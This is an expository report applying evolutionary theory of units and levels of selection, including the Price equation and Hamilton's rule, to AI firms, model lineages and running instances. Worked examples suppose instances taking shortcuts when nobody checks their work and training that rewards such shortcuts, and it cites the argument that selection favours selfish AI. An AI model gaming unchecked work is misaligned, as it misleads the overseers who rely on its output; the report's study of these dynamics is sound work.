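# Units and levels of selection when AI developers, model lineages and instances compete

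## What a unit of selection is, and the candidates in AI

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is a kind of entity whose members vary in their traits, pass those traits on, and survive or multiply at different rates because of them. The individual organism is the standard example. Biologists have also proposed genes, cells, groups and species, and have disputed these proposals for more than half a century. A level of selection is the place in a hierarchy where the differences in success arise, such as among the cells of one body or among the animals of one herd. Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. For example, a tumour grows because its cells divide faster than their neighbours, and its growth can kill the animal.

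AI also has a hierarchy. A developer, meaning a firm or laboratory that trains and releases models, runs many copies of each model at once, turns old models into new ones, and competes with other developers, some of them in rival countries. Several writers expect this competition to shape how AI systems behave. The best-known version is Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems over ones that help people. Anyone making such a prediction first needs to answer the biologists' question of which level selection acts on, because a behaviour that helps one running copy persist may drive away its developer's customers, and a behaviour that wins customers may harm the country they live in.

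### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Biologists call that contribution fitness, and the degree to which offspring resemble their parents in a trait is its heritability. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes Lewontin's version as perhaps the most commonly cited summary and offers two new formulations for two different uses of it. He later treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree.

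The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), a herd of deer, shows how the conditions work together. Some deer run faster than others. Predators catch fewer of the fast ones, which therefore leave more fawns, and the fawns of fast parents tend to be fast, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations. This process stops if any one condition is missing. If all the deer ran equally fast, there would be no faster deer to leave more fawns. If predators caught fast and slow deer alike, speed would make no difference to the number of fawns. And if the fast deer owed their speed to a good pasture that their fawns never saw, the next generation would be no faster than the last.

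Lewontin's conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, but any mechanism can produce it, and Lewontin mentions cultural as well as genetic inheritance. The conditions also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if they divide at different speeds. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After five hours the first has doubled 15 times and the second 10 times, so the first outnumbers the second 32 to 1 and makes up about 97% of the population, though neither has harmed the other or taken its food. So a fast-growing market with room for everyone would not, by itself, exempt AI models from selection.

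The conditions don't require living things either. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put a single RNA molecule into a solution of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made copies, some with errors, and some of the erroneous versions were copied faster than the original. When the researchers added a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA rises more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage, which shows that a variant's fitness depends on its environment.

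The conditions are so general that it is easy to claim almost anything meets them, and Lewontin thought his colleagues had done so. He found an excess of theory about selection on molecules, populations, species and communities, but almost no direct verification in experiments or in nature. Claims about selection in AI call for the same caution.

### Replicators, interactors and beneficiaries

Even in the deer example, the question "what does selection act on?" has more than one good answer. Predators chase whole deer, but each deer dies and the genes that make deer fast persist. Richard Dawkins named these two roles in the 1970s and 1980s. A replicator is anything that gets copied, and a vehicle is the body that houses replicators and helps propagate them. Dawkins argued that the dispute over units of selection should be about replicators.

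The philosopher David Hull objected in 1980 that this account gave the replicator two roles, copying itself and affecting the world in ways that change how many copies it leaves. Hull kept "replicator" for whatever passes on its structure in copying. He called whatever fills the second role an interactor, which interacts with its environment "as a cohesive whole" in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. The deer is the interactor, and its genes are the replicators.

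Dawkins gives replicators the most weight because they are the ultimate beneficiaries of selection, which preserves them over many generations. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors are the causal unit and that they exist at several levels, from genes through organisms to groups. The disagreement is partly about how to record evolutionary change and partly about what causes it. One can accurately record the herd's whole history as a change in gene frequencies, but that record will leave out the wolves that helped cause the change.

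Besides the questions about replicators and interactors, Elisabeth Lloyd, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, asks which entity benefits in the long run and which entity shows adaptations. "Benefit" here means leaving descendants or copies, and implies nothing about welfare. She separates two senses of "adaptation". In the first, selection only makes an existing trait more common, as when dark peppered moths spread in industrial districts because they suited the changed surroundings. In the second, many rounds of selection build up a new trait, such as the new beak shapes of Darwin's finches. The first could happen among AI models if users simply moved from some existing models to others. The second would need modifications that build on one another in a consistent direction.

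Two refinements in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* are relevant to things that people copy by computer. First, Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, which can be the ancestors of an indefinitely long line, from dead-end replicators, which cannot. The DNA in a hen's egg is a germ-line replicator and the DNA in her wing is a dead-end replicator, though both carry the same information. Second, accounts of reproduction differ on what must pass from parent to offspring. James Griesemer's "reproducer" requires some material overlap between the generations, while Godfrey-Smith's requires only that one can tell who came from whom, and roughly where one individual ends and the next begins. A model that a developer trains from scratch, using the methods that produced its predecessor, would meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement more easily than Griesemer's.

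### Altruism and the dispute over groups

Altruism made this more than a question of definitions. In biology, a behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the fitness of the animal that performs it and raises another's. Worker ants are the extreme case, since they rear the queen's young and leave none of their own. If selection acts only on differences between individuals, such behaviour should disappear, yet it is common.

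*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example in which animals live in pairs, and each leaves three offspring if neither helps the other. An altruist gives its partner four extra offspring and has one fewer of its own. Two altruists therefore leave six offspring each, and two non-altruists leave three each. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves two and its partner leaves seven.

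| Pair | Offspring of each altruist | Offspring of each non-altruist | Total for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two non-altruists | – | 3 | 6 |
| One of each | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Two altruists | 6 | – | 12 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist has two offspring and the non-altruist has seven, but pairs with more altruists have more offspring in total. Whether altruism spreads depends on who pairs with whom. If half the population are altruists and pairs form at random, altruists average four offspring and non-altruists five, so altruism declines. If altruists pair only with altruists, they average six offspring and non-altruists average three, so altruism spreads. In general, it spreads when an altruist's chance of having an altruistic partner exceeds a non-altruist's chance by more than 25 percentage points.

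The first explanation for altruism was that it spreads because it is good for the group. Darwin had suggested something similar about moral instincts, according to *The rise, fall and resurrection of group selection* (2005). By the 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards was vocally advocating the idea. He thought that animals restrain their own breeding to keep their population from outgrowing its food supply. Many biologists of the time assumed without much argument that traits evolve for the good of the group or the species.

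George Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked that assumption in the mid-1960s. Williams argued that selection on individuals explained most of the supposed group adaptations more simply. Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection needed special conditions. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) lists these as small groups, low migration, high relatedness within groups, and groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Otherwise selfish individuals move into altruistic groups and take them over. W. D. Hamilton offered kin selection as a rival explanation. Hamilton's rule holds that selection favours a social behaviour when *rb* − *c* > 0, where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *r* the relatedness between them. With the numbers above, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, so *r* must exceed one quarter, which is the 25-point threshold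 again. The relatedness that matters is similarity in the trait itself. Kramer and Meunier point out that altruism fails even among close relatives if those who receive the help do not carry the gene for it.

For some twenty years, group selection was a textbook example of bad evolutionary reasoning. Biologists who revived it from the 1970s onwards made a weaker claim. They accepted that selection within groups often undermines selection between them, and treated the relative strength of the two as something to measure. Group selection matters when groups differ in a trait and the advantage of the better groups outweighs the advantage of selfish members within each group. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from breeding experiments. When William Muir bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, within six generations he had a strain so aggressive that many birds died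 in attacks, because the most productive hens had succeeded partly by harming their cage-mates.

Biologists still disagree about multilevel selection, though less about facts than they once did. Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists consider it formally equivalent to kin selection, since both divide up the same total change, which the Price equation states exactly. Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies, reply that two models can give the same total and still attribute it to different causes. Undergraduate biology textbooks are less favorable, and *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* finds that of 33 textbook passages on the controversy, 67% do not support multilevel selection and 9% support it fully.

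During the revival, biologists also distinguished two meanings of "group fitness", which they label MLS-1 and MLS-2. In MLS-1, a group's fitness is the average or total fitness of its members, and the group matters as the setting in which they succeed or fail. In MLS-2, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. In the example above, the altruistic pairs have the highest MLS-1 fitness, but Kramer and Meunier give all the pairs the same MLS-2 fitness because each pair produces one new group.

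### How developers train, copy and retire models

To train a language model, a program adjusts a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, until it predicts a very large collection of text well. Further training on examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks turns this predictor into an assistant. The data, code and methods make up the training recipe. The finished weights are a computer file, which anyone who holds it can copy exactly. To deploy the model, the developer loads copies of the file onto many chips. Each conversation or task is handled by an instance, a running copy with its own context and memory. The weights usually don't change during use, so whatever an instance learns is lost when it ends unless somebody saves it as notes or training data. The developer, or an outsider if the weights are public, can fine-tune the model by continuing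 its training on new material, which produces a descendant that shares most of its parent's abilities. A lineage is a model together with the models derived from it by fine-tuning, merging or succession. Traits can also pass between lineages, which is called horizontal transfer, when people merge the weights of several models or train one model on the outputs of another. Eventually the developer withdraws the model from service but often keeps the file, so retirement, unlike death, can be reversed.

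### The candidates

*Selection* (2001), in the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences, rates each level of biological organisation by how much its members vary, how quickly they turn over and how faithfully they inherit. Genes rate high on all three. Species rate as "variable" for variation and inheritance and "very low" for turnover, so selection among species has few rounds in which to act. The same properties are worth assessing for six candidate units in AI, which differ greatly in size. A national ecosystem here means a country's developers, chips, data, capital, users and rules taken together.

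| Candidate | Variation | Inheritance | Birth | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | Do instances of one model differ in anything besides their prompts and memories? | Does anything that one instance learns reach later instances? | Does a new session count, or only an instance that another instance starts? | Does an instance die when its session closes, or when its saved memory disappears? |
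| Weights | How differently do rival models behave? | Is an exact copy an offspring, or more of the same individual? | Is it the end of a training run, or each new copy on a server? | Is it withdrawal from service, or deletion of the last copy? |
| Fine-tuned descendant | How far does fine-tuning move a model from its parent? | Which of the parent's traits survive the change? | Is it the release of the new weights, or their first use? | Is it disuse, or the lack of further descendants? |
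| Training recipe | Do developers' data, code and methods differ in ways that change behaviour? | Do recipes spread through staff who change jobs, publications and imitation? | How large a change makes a new recipe? | Is it the last training run that uses the recipe? |
| Firm | Do firms differ in lasting habits, such as how much they test before release? | Does a firm resemble its own past, or the firm its founders left? | Is it founding, a spin-off, or the first model? | Is it bankruptcy, a merger, or giving up training? |
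| National ecosystem | Do countries differ in ways that persist? | Do governments copy one another's policies? | Can one ecosystem give rise to another? | What would its death be, short of losing every developer? |

How one defines birth and death determines how one measures fitness, and different definitions can rank the same models in opposite orders. One model might run as ten million instances for a year and leave no successor, while another has few users but provides the starting weights for the developer's next five releases. The first is far fitter if one counts copies, but the second is fitter if one counts successors. In terms of Dawkins's distinction, the copies on the servers resemble the DNA in a hen's wing, and the file from which the developer trains the next version resembles the DNA in the egg. The parallel is imperfect, since no wing cell can become a chick, while any complete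 copy of a model's weights can start a new line if somebody obtains it and continues the training.

Weights can also fill both of Hull's roles. As a file, they are a replicator that can be copied with very high fidelity. They become an interactor when they are loaded onto chips and answer questions, because they then interact as a whole with users, tests and competitors, and their success affects how many copies the developer runs. Spiegelman's RNA fills both roles too, since the molecule serves as the template and its own properties determine how fast the enzyme copies it. One could equally describe the instance as the interactor and the weights as its genes. That description is more useful if instances of the same model fare differently because of their memories, since identical weights cannot explain the difference.

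The training recipe is another candidate for the replicator. When a developer fine-tunes an old model, the resulting model inherits its weights, but when the developer trains a new model from scratch with an improved version of the old recipe, the new model inherits the recipe and no weights, so the recipe is the better candidate. A single developer may do both in the same year.

Weights, instances and firms correspond only loosely to genes, organisms and groups. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, while a weights file is normally copied whole. Deer in a herd differ genetically, but all instances of one model run on the same weights, which makes them look more like the cells of a single body. A firm also designs its models, which has no counterpart in a herd. Gould and Lloyd's view that interactors exist at several levels helps here because it lets us ask what happens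 at each level without first deciding which one is "the individual".

A firm can have high group fitness in one sense and low group fitness in the other. If a firm is treated as a group of models, its MLS-1 fitness is the combined use of everything it has released, and its MLS-2 fitness is the number of new firms that come out of it, as when senior staff leave to found a competitor. A firm may gain users every quarter and never produce another firm, or lose its founders and market share and still be the ancestor of much of the industry.

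## The Price equation on one level and on two

Developers change their AI systems both by running more copies of the models that do well and by altering the models they keep. Anyone who claims that selection has made AI systems more or less cooperative needs a way to separate these two influences. A claim about the level of selection also requires separating what happens within each developer from what happens between developers. The Price equation is the standard tool for both tasks. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972.

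The Price equation needs only an earlier population, a later one, and a rule that links each later member to an earlier one, so it can be applied to things without genes. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann 2025) retells Price's example of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. The apples in the basket are better on average than those in the shop, and each apple's "descendant" is the same apple a few minutes later. If the shopper also bruises the apples by handling them, their quality falls. The equation has one term for the effect of choosing and another for the effect of bruising.

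### One level

Krupp's (2024) *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* gives the full derivation, which takes a few lines of algebra. Each entity in the earlier population has a trait value *z*. For a yes-or-no trait, *z* is 1 or 0, and the average of *z* is the proportion that has the trait. An entity's relative fitness *w* is its number of descendants divided by the population's average number, so *w* averages 1. Its descendants have an average trait value of *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is their average difference from their ancestor. E( ) is the average over the earlier population.

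1. The old average is E(*z*).
2. The new average counts each entity's descendants in proportion to their number, so it is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), or E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
3. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
4. Because E(*w*) = 1, one can write E(*z*) as E(*w*)E(*z*). The difference E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*) is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*.

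The result is the one-level Price equation:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term, which is positive when entities with more of the trait leave more descendants. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term, which covers all change due to descendants differing from their ancestors.

Suppose that developers A and B run 100 instances each. Some instances cooperate by spending part of their computing budget on maintaining tools that all of their developer's instances use. They do this because of saved instructions, which the developer copies along with the instance. A has 80 cooperative instances and B has 20. Every month both developers replace their instances with new copies, making more copies of those that got more done. A cooperative instance leaves 0.8 + *p* copies and any other instance leaves 1 + *p*, where *p* is the share of its developer's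 instances that cooperate.

| | Instances | Copies left by each | Total copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, cooperative | 80 | 1.6 | 128 |
| A, other | 20 | 1.8 | 36 |
| B, cooperative | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| B, other | 80 | 1.2 | 96 |

Of the 280 copies, 148 are cooperative, so the cooperative share rises from 50% to 52.9%. If we ignore who runs which instances, cooperators leave 1.48 copies on average, the others leave 1.32, and the overall average is 1.4. The selection term is therefore ½ × 1.48/1.4 − ½ = +0.0286. The transmission term is zero because every copy is exact.

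If one in ten of the cooperators' copies loses the disposition, perhaps because somebody edits the instructions, selection still contributes +0.0286, but the transmission term is −0.0529 and the cooperative share falls to 47.6%. Any loss above 5.4% outweighs selection. A developer's edits could easily cause a larger loss than that, so a fall in cooperation doesn't show that selection worked against it.

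The two terms overlap, since *w* appears in both. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, ask what would have happened if one of the two influences had been absent. In the example, if every instance had left 1.4 copies, the edits alone would have cut the cooperative share by 0.05. The actual fall was 0.0243, so selection made a difference of +0.0257. If all copies had been exact, the share would have risen by 0.0286, so the edits made a difference of −0.0529. The two differences don't add up to the total, because cooperators leave more copies, which exposes more copies to editing. Some biologists prefer to rearrange the equation to put this overlap in the selection term, which makes selection +0.0257 and transmission −0.05. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sees no reason to choose one arrangement for all purposes.

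The original equation also cannot account for newcomers, because it requires every later member to descend from an earlier one. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a third term for them. A model that a new firm trains from scratch might count as a newcomer. If a third developer entered the example with 70 uncooperative instances, these would make up a fifth of the new population, and the cooperative share would fall to 42.3% even though selection among the original instances still favoured cooperation. In the special case where the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, the selection term is a variance and cannot be negative. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Harris (2026) re-examines in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* for systems that design their own successors.

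### Two levels

The share of cooperators fell at both developers, from 80% to 78.0% at A and from 20% to 17.2% at B. Their overall share still rose because A, which had most of the cooperators, grew from 100 instances to 164, while B grew only to 116.

Price's extension separates these two effects, and Frank obtains it by applying the equation to itself. Treat each developer as a single entity. Let *Z* be its cooperative share and *W* the average relative fitness of its instances. The one-level equation for developers is then

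change in the average of *z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W*Δ*Z*)

Here Δ*Z* is the change in the cooperative share inside a developer. That is itself a change in an average, so the one-level equation applies to it too. It equals the covariance of *w* and *z* among the developer's own instances, plus their transmission term, both divided by *W*. When one substitutes this for Δ*Z*, the *W*s cancel:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(Cov of *w* and *z* inside each developer) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

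The covariance between developers is between-group selection, the average covariance within developers is within-group selection, and the last term is transmission, as before. When groups differ in size, the averages weight each group by its number of members. One can repeat the substitution for each additional level of the hierarchy, such as instances within developers within countries.

In the example, *W* is 1.64/1.4 = 1.171 for A and 1.16/1.4 = 0.829 for B. Each differs from the average of 1 by 0.171, and each developer's cooperative share differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.3. The between-group term is the product of these two differences, +0.0514. Within either developer, a cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer copies than a non-cooperator, or 0.143 fewer in relative terms, and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The within-group term is −0.143 × 0.16 = −0.0229. The two terms add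 up to +0.0286, the same total as before.

### When cooperation spreads

Let *b* be the extra copies that an instance gains as its developer's cooperative share goes from none to all, and *c* the copies that a cooperator gives up. In the example, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.2. An instance leaves a constant plus *bp*, minus *c* if it cooperates, so a developer's average is a constant plus (*b* − *c*)*Z*. Apart from division by the average number of copies, the between-group term is then (*b* − *c*) times the variance between developers, and the within-group term is −*c* times the variance inside them. Their sum is

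*b* × (variance between developers) − *c* × (total variance)

which is positive when

variance between developers / total variance > *c* / *b*

With shares of 80% and 20%, the variance between the developers is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25. The ratio is 0.36, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so cooperation spreads.

With 60 cooperators at A and 40 at B, and the same costs and benefits, A ends up with 148 copies, 84 of them cooperative, and B with 132, 48 of them cooperative. The cooperative share falls from 50% to 47.1%. The variance between developers falls to 0.01, which is 0.04 of the total variance. The between-group term shrinks to +0.0057, while the within-group term grows to −0.0343. The overall cooperative share would hold steady if A and B started with about 72% and 28% cooperators. With costs and benefits fixed, whether selection favours a behaviour can depend entirely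 on how unevenly developers have adopted it.

This condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. Biologists who derive the rule from the Price equation define relatedness, *r*, as a statistical slope, the amount by which a partner's trait rises with one's own. A cooperator in the example runs at a developer where, on average, 68% of instances cooperate, and a non-cooperator at one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is *r*, and it equals the between-group share of the variance. So the condition becomes *rb* > *c*. No common ancestry is involved, because this relatedness comes only from cooperators being concentrated at the same developer. (The benefit counts the small part that returns to the cooperator itself. With 100 instances, a cooperator gives 0.99 copies to its neighbours and gets 0.01 back.)

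Kramer and Meunier explain that, in multilevel terms, sorting like with like helps cooperation because it makes groups more uniform inside, which leaves less room for selection within them. In the extreme case, every instance at A cooperates and none at B does, so the within-group term is zero and the cooperative share rises from 50% to 64.3% in one month. This would be the case if each developer ran a single, perfectly consistent model.

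Sorting can also weaken over time. If the original example continues under the same rules, the cooperative share climbs to about 60% in the fifth month, then declines, and is below half by the eleventh. By the fifth month A, the more cooperative firm, runs 86% of all instances. With so few left at B, the differences between the developers make up only 18% of the variance, below the threshold of 20%. From then on, selection inside A matters most. Cooperation would last longer if new firms kept forming with very different shares of cooperators, or if A stopped its uncooperative instances from multiplying faster than its cooperative ones.

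### Two ways to count a group's success

In these calculations a developer's fitness is the average fitness of its instances, which is group fitness in the MLS-1 sense, counted in members. Fitness in the MLS-2 sense is the number of daughter groups, and using it can give a result with the opposite sign. Suppose A grows to 164 instances and founds no new firms, while two teams leave B to start their own, each with B's 20% cooperative share. With one firm now at 80% and three at 20%, the average firm's cooperative share has dropped from 50% to 35%, even if the proportion of cooperators among all the original firms' instances has risen.

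Both figures are correct. The one-level equation also applies to firms, with new firms as descendants, which gives a selection term of −0.15. It then measures the change in the average firm, while the two-level equation measures the change in the average instance. Krupp, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, calls the first quantity "collective fitness2" and the second "collective fitness1", and notes that most models of group selection use the second. The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew the distinction in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that researchers had quarrelled needlessly because they did not separate the different goals of studying multilevel selection. A regulator who wants to know how most running AI systems behave should count instances, and one who wants to know what kind of company the industry tends to produce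 should count daughter firms.

### Disputes over what the terms mean

The Price equation is true by definition, and its critics think that this makes it empty. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Frank replies that he had called the equation a tautology in 1995, and that a mathematical equivalence is useful if it makes reasoning easier or reveals a connection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that remark. He argues that the equation supplies a general definition of selection, which no particular model can do. Price himself had told Hamilton by 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. He said that it did not distinguish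 selection pressure from the properties of the population.

Both sides accept that the equation alone predicts nothing. The first month's counts from A and B are enough to fill in every term, but not to predict that cooperation would peak in the fifth month. That prediction also required a rule for how many copies each instance leaves, and the assumption that the rule would hold. Frank makes the general point that whether one can follow a population through time depends on the assumptions one adds, and that any method with the same assumptions can do it equally well.

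Van Veelen's later work makes a more specific objection, which is harder to answer. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation is so general that its terms lose their meaning, except in simple cases. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* argues that there is a Price-like identity for every statistical model of how traits affect fitness. All of these identities hold for any data and give the right direction of change, so the fact that the familiar one is always true is no reason to prefer it. Van Veelen shows this with artificial data on 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values. When fitness depended on the square of the trait, with no linear effect, the linear version still balanced exactly and gave a linear effect of 0.984.

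The same thing can happen to the *b* and *c* of Hamilton's rule. Suppose the shared tools at A and B help only the instances that also maintain them. Non-cooperators always leave one copy, and cooperators leave 1 + *p* − 0.2. A straight-line fit to shares of 80% and 20% gives a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of −0.3, as if cooperation paid for itself. If B's share is 40% instead, the fit gives 0.64 and −0.36. The true rule has not changed, and the cost in it is 0.2 both times. Van Veelen would add a term for the interaction, as the biologist David Queller did in 1985:

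*r*₁*b*₁ + *r*₂*b*₂ > *c*

In this version, *b*₁ is the benefit that anyone receives, *b*₂ is the extra benefit when both partners cooperate, and each has its own relatedness. Birch and Okasha (2015) had already distinguished three versions of Hamilton's rule: a general version that is always true, an approximate version that assumes weak selection, and a special version that needs further restrictions.

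Gardner replies that the equation does not assume a linear relationship. The slope of the best-fitting line, multiplied by the variance of the trait, gives the selection term exactly, however badly the line fits. Van Veelen accepts the arithmetic but denies that the slope of a badly fitting line describes the trait's effect. This objection seems right for anyone who wants to apply a result from one setting to another. Estimates of *b* and *c* from one group of AI developers would be a poor guide to another group with a different mix of models, unless someone had first checked for interactions. The commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* notes that Van Veelen's rule doesn't predict the outcome of selection either, since one must still specify that outcome in advance.

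The between-group term in the two-level split can be large even when group membership has no effect on fitness. Okasha and Otsuka give the example of a trait that affects only its bearer. Suppose fast instances leave 1.6 copies and slow ones 1.2, whoever runs them, and that 80% of A's instances and 20% of B's are fast. The share of fast instances rises from 50% to 57.1%. The equation assigns 0.0257 of that 0.0714 increase to the between-group term, though moving an instance from A to B would not change how many copies it leaves. A's instances do better on average only because more of them are fast.

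Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth brought into evolutionary biology in 1987, avoids this mistake. It regresses each individual's fitness on both its own trait and its group's average trait. Group selection is then the effect of the group's average, with the individual's own trait held constant, multiplied by the variance between groups. For speed, that effect is zero. But the method can wrongly indicate group selection in other cases. Suppose each developer has a fixed budget for 140 new copies, and cooperation only shifts copies from cooperators to their neighbours. The developers grow equally, so neither is outcompeting the other. The regression still gives a positive effect of the group's average, because a cooperator loses fewer copies when it has fewer uncooperative neighbours.

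| Case (shares of 80% and 20%) | Total change | Price split: between / within | Contextual split: between / within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation helps the developer's instances | +0.0286 | +0.0514 / −0.0229 | +0.0643 / −0.0357 |
| Speed helps only the fast instance | +0.0714 | +0.0257 / +0.0457 | 0 / +0.0714 |
| Cooperators lose copies under a fixed budget | −0.0229 | 0 / −0.0229 | +0.0129 / −0.0357 |

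Each method has its defenders. Krupp reports the biologist Charles Goodnight's reply that, under a fixed budget, selection between groups must be acting and exactly cancelling the effect of selection within them on the groups' success. Krupp disagrees, arguing that the groups succeed equally only because their resources are fixed. Gardner objects that contextual analysis always treats the individual's fitness as the target of selection, so whatever it measures is not group selection in the traditional sense. Frank doesn't regard the two methods as rivals, because substituting the fitted line into the Price equation gives the contextual split. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't settle which row of figures to believe when they disagree.

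Krupp and Okasha conclude that one has to diagram what affects what before choosing the statistics. Their test is whether the trait directly affects the fitness of the members or of the whole group. Krupp gives the example of a ship on which some sailors may thrive while others die, but all depend in the same way on whether the ship gets back to harbour. The same counts of copies for A and B could result from selection at either level. If cooperation raises an instance's output because the shared tools work better, the instances are affecting one another, and on Krupp's account selection acts on instances. If cooperation attracts customers, and the developer spends the income on chips for all its instances alike, the gain comes through the firm's success, and selection acts on firms. An experiment could distinguish the two, for example by giving A's tools to B's instances and watching whether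 they multiply faster.

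## Running instances, and when copies act as one unit

At developers A and B, the instances differed because of saved instructions that each developer copied along with them. Without these, all of A's instances would be as alike as the cells of one body, and it would be unclear whether each was an individual.

Some plants are just as hard to count. In the essay *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Anyone can fell one tree and leave the rest standing, so each tree is an individual in one sense, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI systems often resembles that of plants more than that of people. Lawyers need a way to count AIs because, as the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out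 in *How to Count AIs*, when an AI agent causes harm, somebody must first establish which AI did it. This is hard because agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can copy, split and merge, and even one agent is often a set of instances running on several models.

For selection the question is narrower, namely whether instances meet Lewontin's three conditions.

### Exact copies in the Price equation

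Let *z* be any property of a model's weights, such as the probability they give to taking a shortcut when nobody checks the work. Every instance of the model has the same *z*, so *z* has zero covariance with success, and the selection term of the Price equation is zero however unequally the instances succeed. The transmission term is also zero because the copies are exact. A developer could start 1,000 instances, delete all but the best performer, start 1,000 more from that one, and repeat this every day for a year without changing the weights.

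The cells in a body aren't exact copies of one another. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes mutations that make a cell ignore the instruction to stop dividing. The cell's descendants inherit the mutation and can form a tumour. Nothing equivalent happens in a fleet of instances unless somebody alters the weights of some copies. The developer is then running two versions of the model, and selection can act between them.

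Instances with the same weights can behave differently, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose each instance has an even chance of taking a shortcut, and 50 of 100 instances take one. Shortcuts save time, so these instances leave an average of 1.2 copies each and the others leave 0.8. If *z* is now 1 for an instance that took a shortcut and 0 for one that didn't, the selection term is ½ × 1.2 − ½ = +0.1. But the new instances run on the same weights, so each has an even chance of taking a shortcut, whichever instance it came from. Compared with their ancestors, the descendants of shortcut-takers have an average *z* that is 0.5 lower, and the descendants of the others have one that is 0.5 higher. The transmission term is therefore ½ × 1.2 × (−0.5) + ½ × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, which cancels the selection term.

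The result changes if each instance leaves a note on how it did the job. Suppose reading the notes raises the chance of taking a shortcut to 75% among the descendants of shortcut-takers and lowers it to 25% among the other descendants. The transmission term shrinks to −0.05, and the share of shortcut-takers rises from 50% to 55%. All the instances have the same weights, so the inheritance comes entirely from the notes.

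### What instances pass on

Apart from chance differences, instances of one model can differ in their prompts, tools, roles and memories. A company that deploys a model usually writes one prompt and copies it almost perfectly into every new instance. If the company tries several prompts and drops those that bring in fewer sales, the prompts undergo selection, and the instances are their interactors. A new instance has the same tools and roles as its predecessor only if whoever assigns them keeps the assignment unchanged, though an instance that starts other instances can often make the assignments itself.

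Instances most plausibly inherit traits from one another through memory. If an instance saves notes for whichever instance continues its work, its successor will resemble it in whatever the notes cover. The notes are then the replicator, and an instance's fitness is the number of later instances that start from its notes. Notes are a worse replicator than a weights file because a successor can misread, shorten or ignore them.

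Competition among identical copies can change the weights of their successors if it happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs many instances on the same tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights to make the behaviour of the high scorers more likely. All later instances run on the adjusted weights. If instances that took shortcuts scored higher, the next version of the model would take shortcuts more often.

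### The instance as a quantity of compute

Anyone building a formal model has to define an instance first. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define it as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and treat it as the individual. If the reference model needs one chip and a larger model needs eight, each running copy of the larger model counts as eight instances. Population size therefore measures compute, not the number of models or conversations. A lineage is the set of instances, such as those of one model family or training recipe, that share a heritable policy, defined as the probability of taking a particular action. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year, and an instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle.

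These definitions avoid the difficulty with exact copies. All instances of a lineage have the same policy, so selection can act only on differences between lineages. In this report's terms, the lineage is the unit of selection, and the instance is the unit in which Lo and Zhao count its success. Counting instances can make an efficiency gain look like failure. If a developer compresses its model to run on half the chips and still serves the same customers, the lineage loses half its population.

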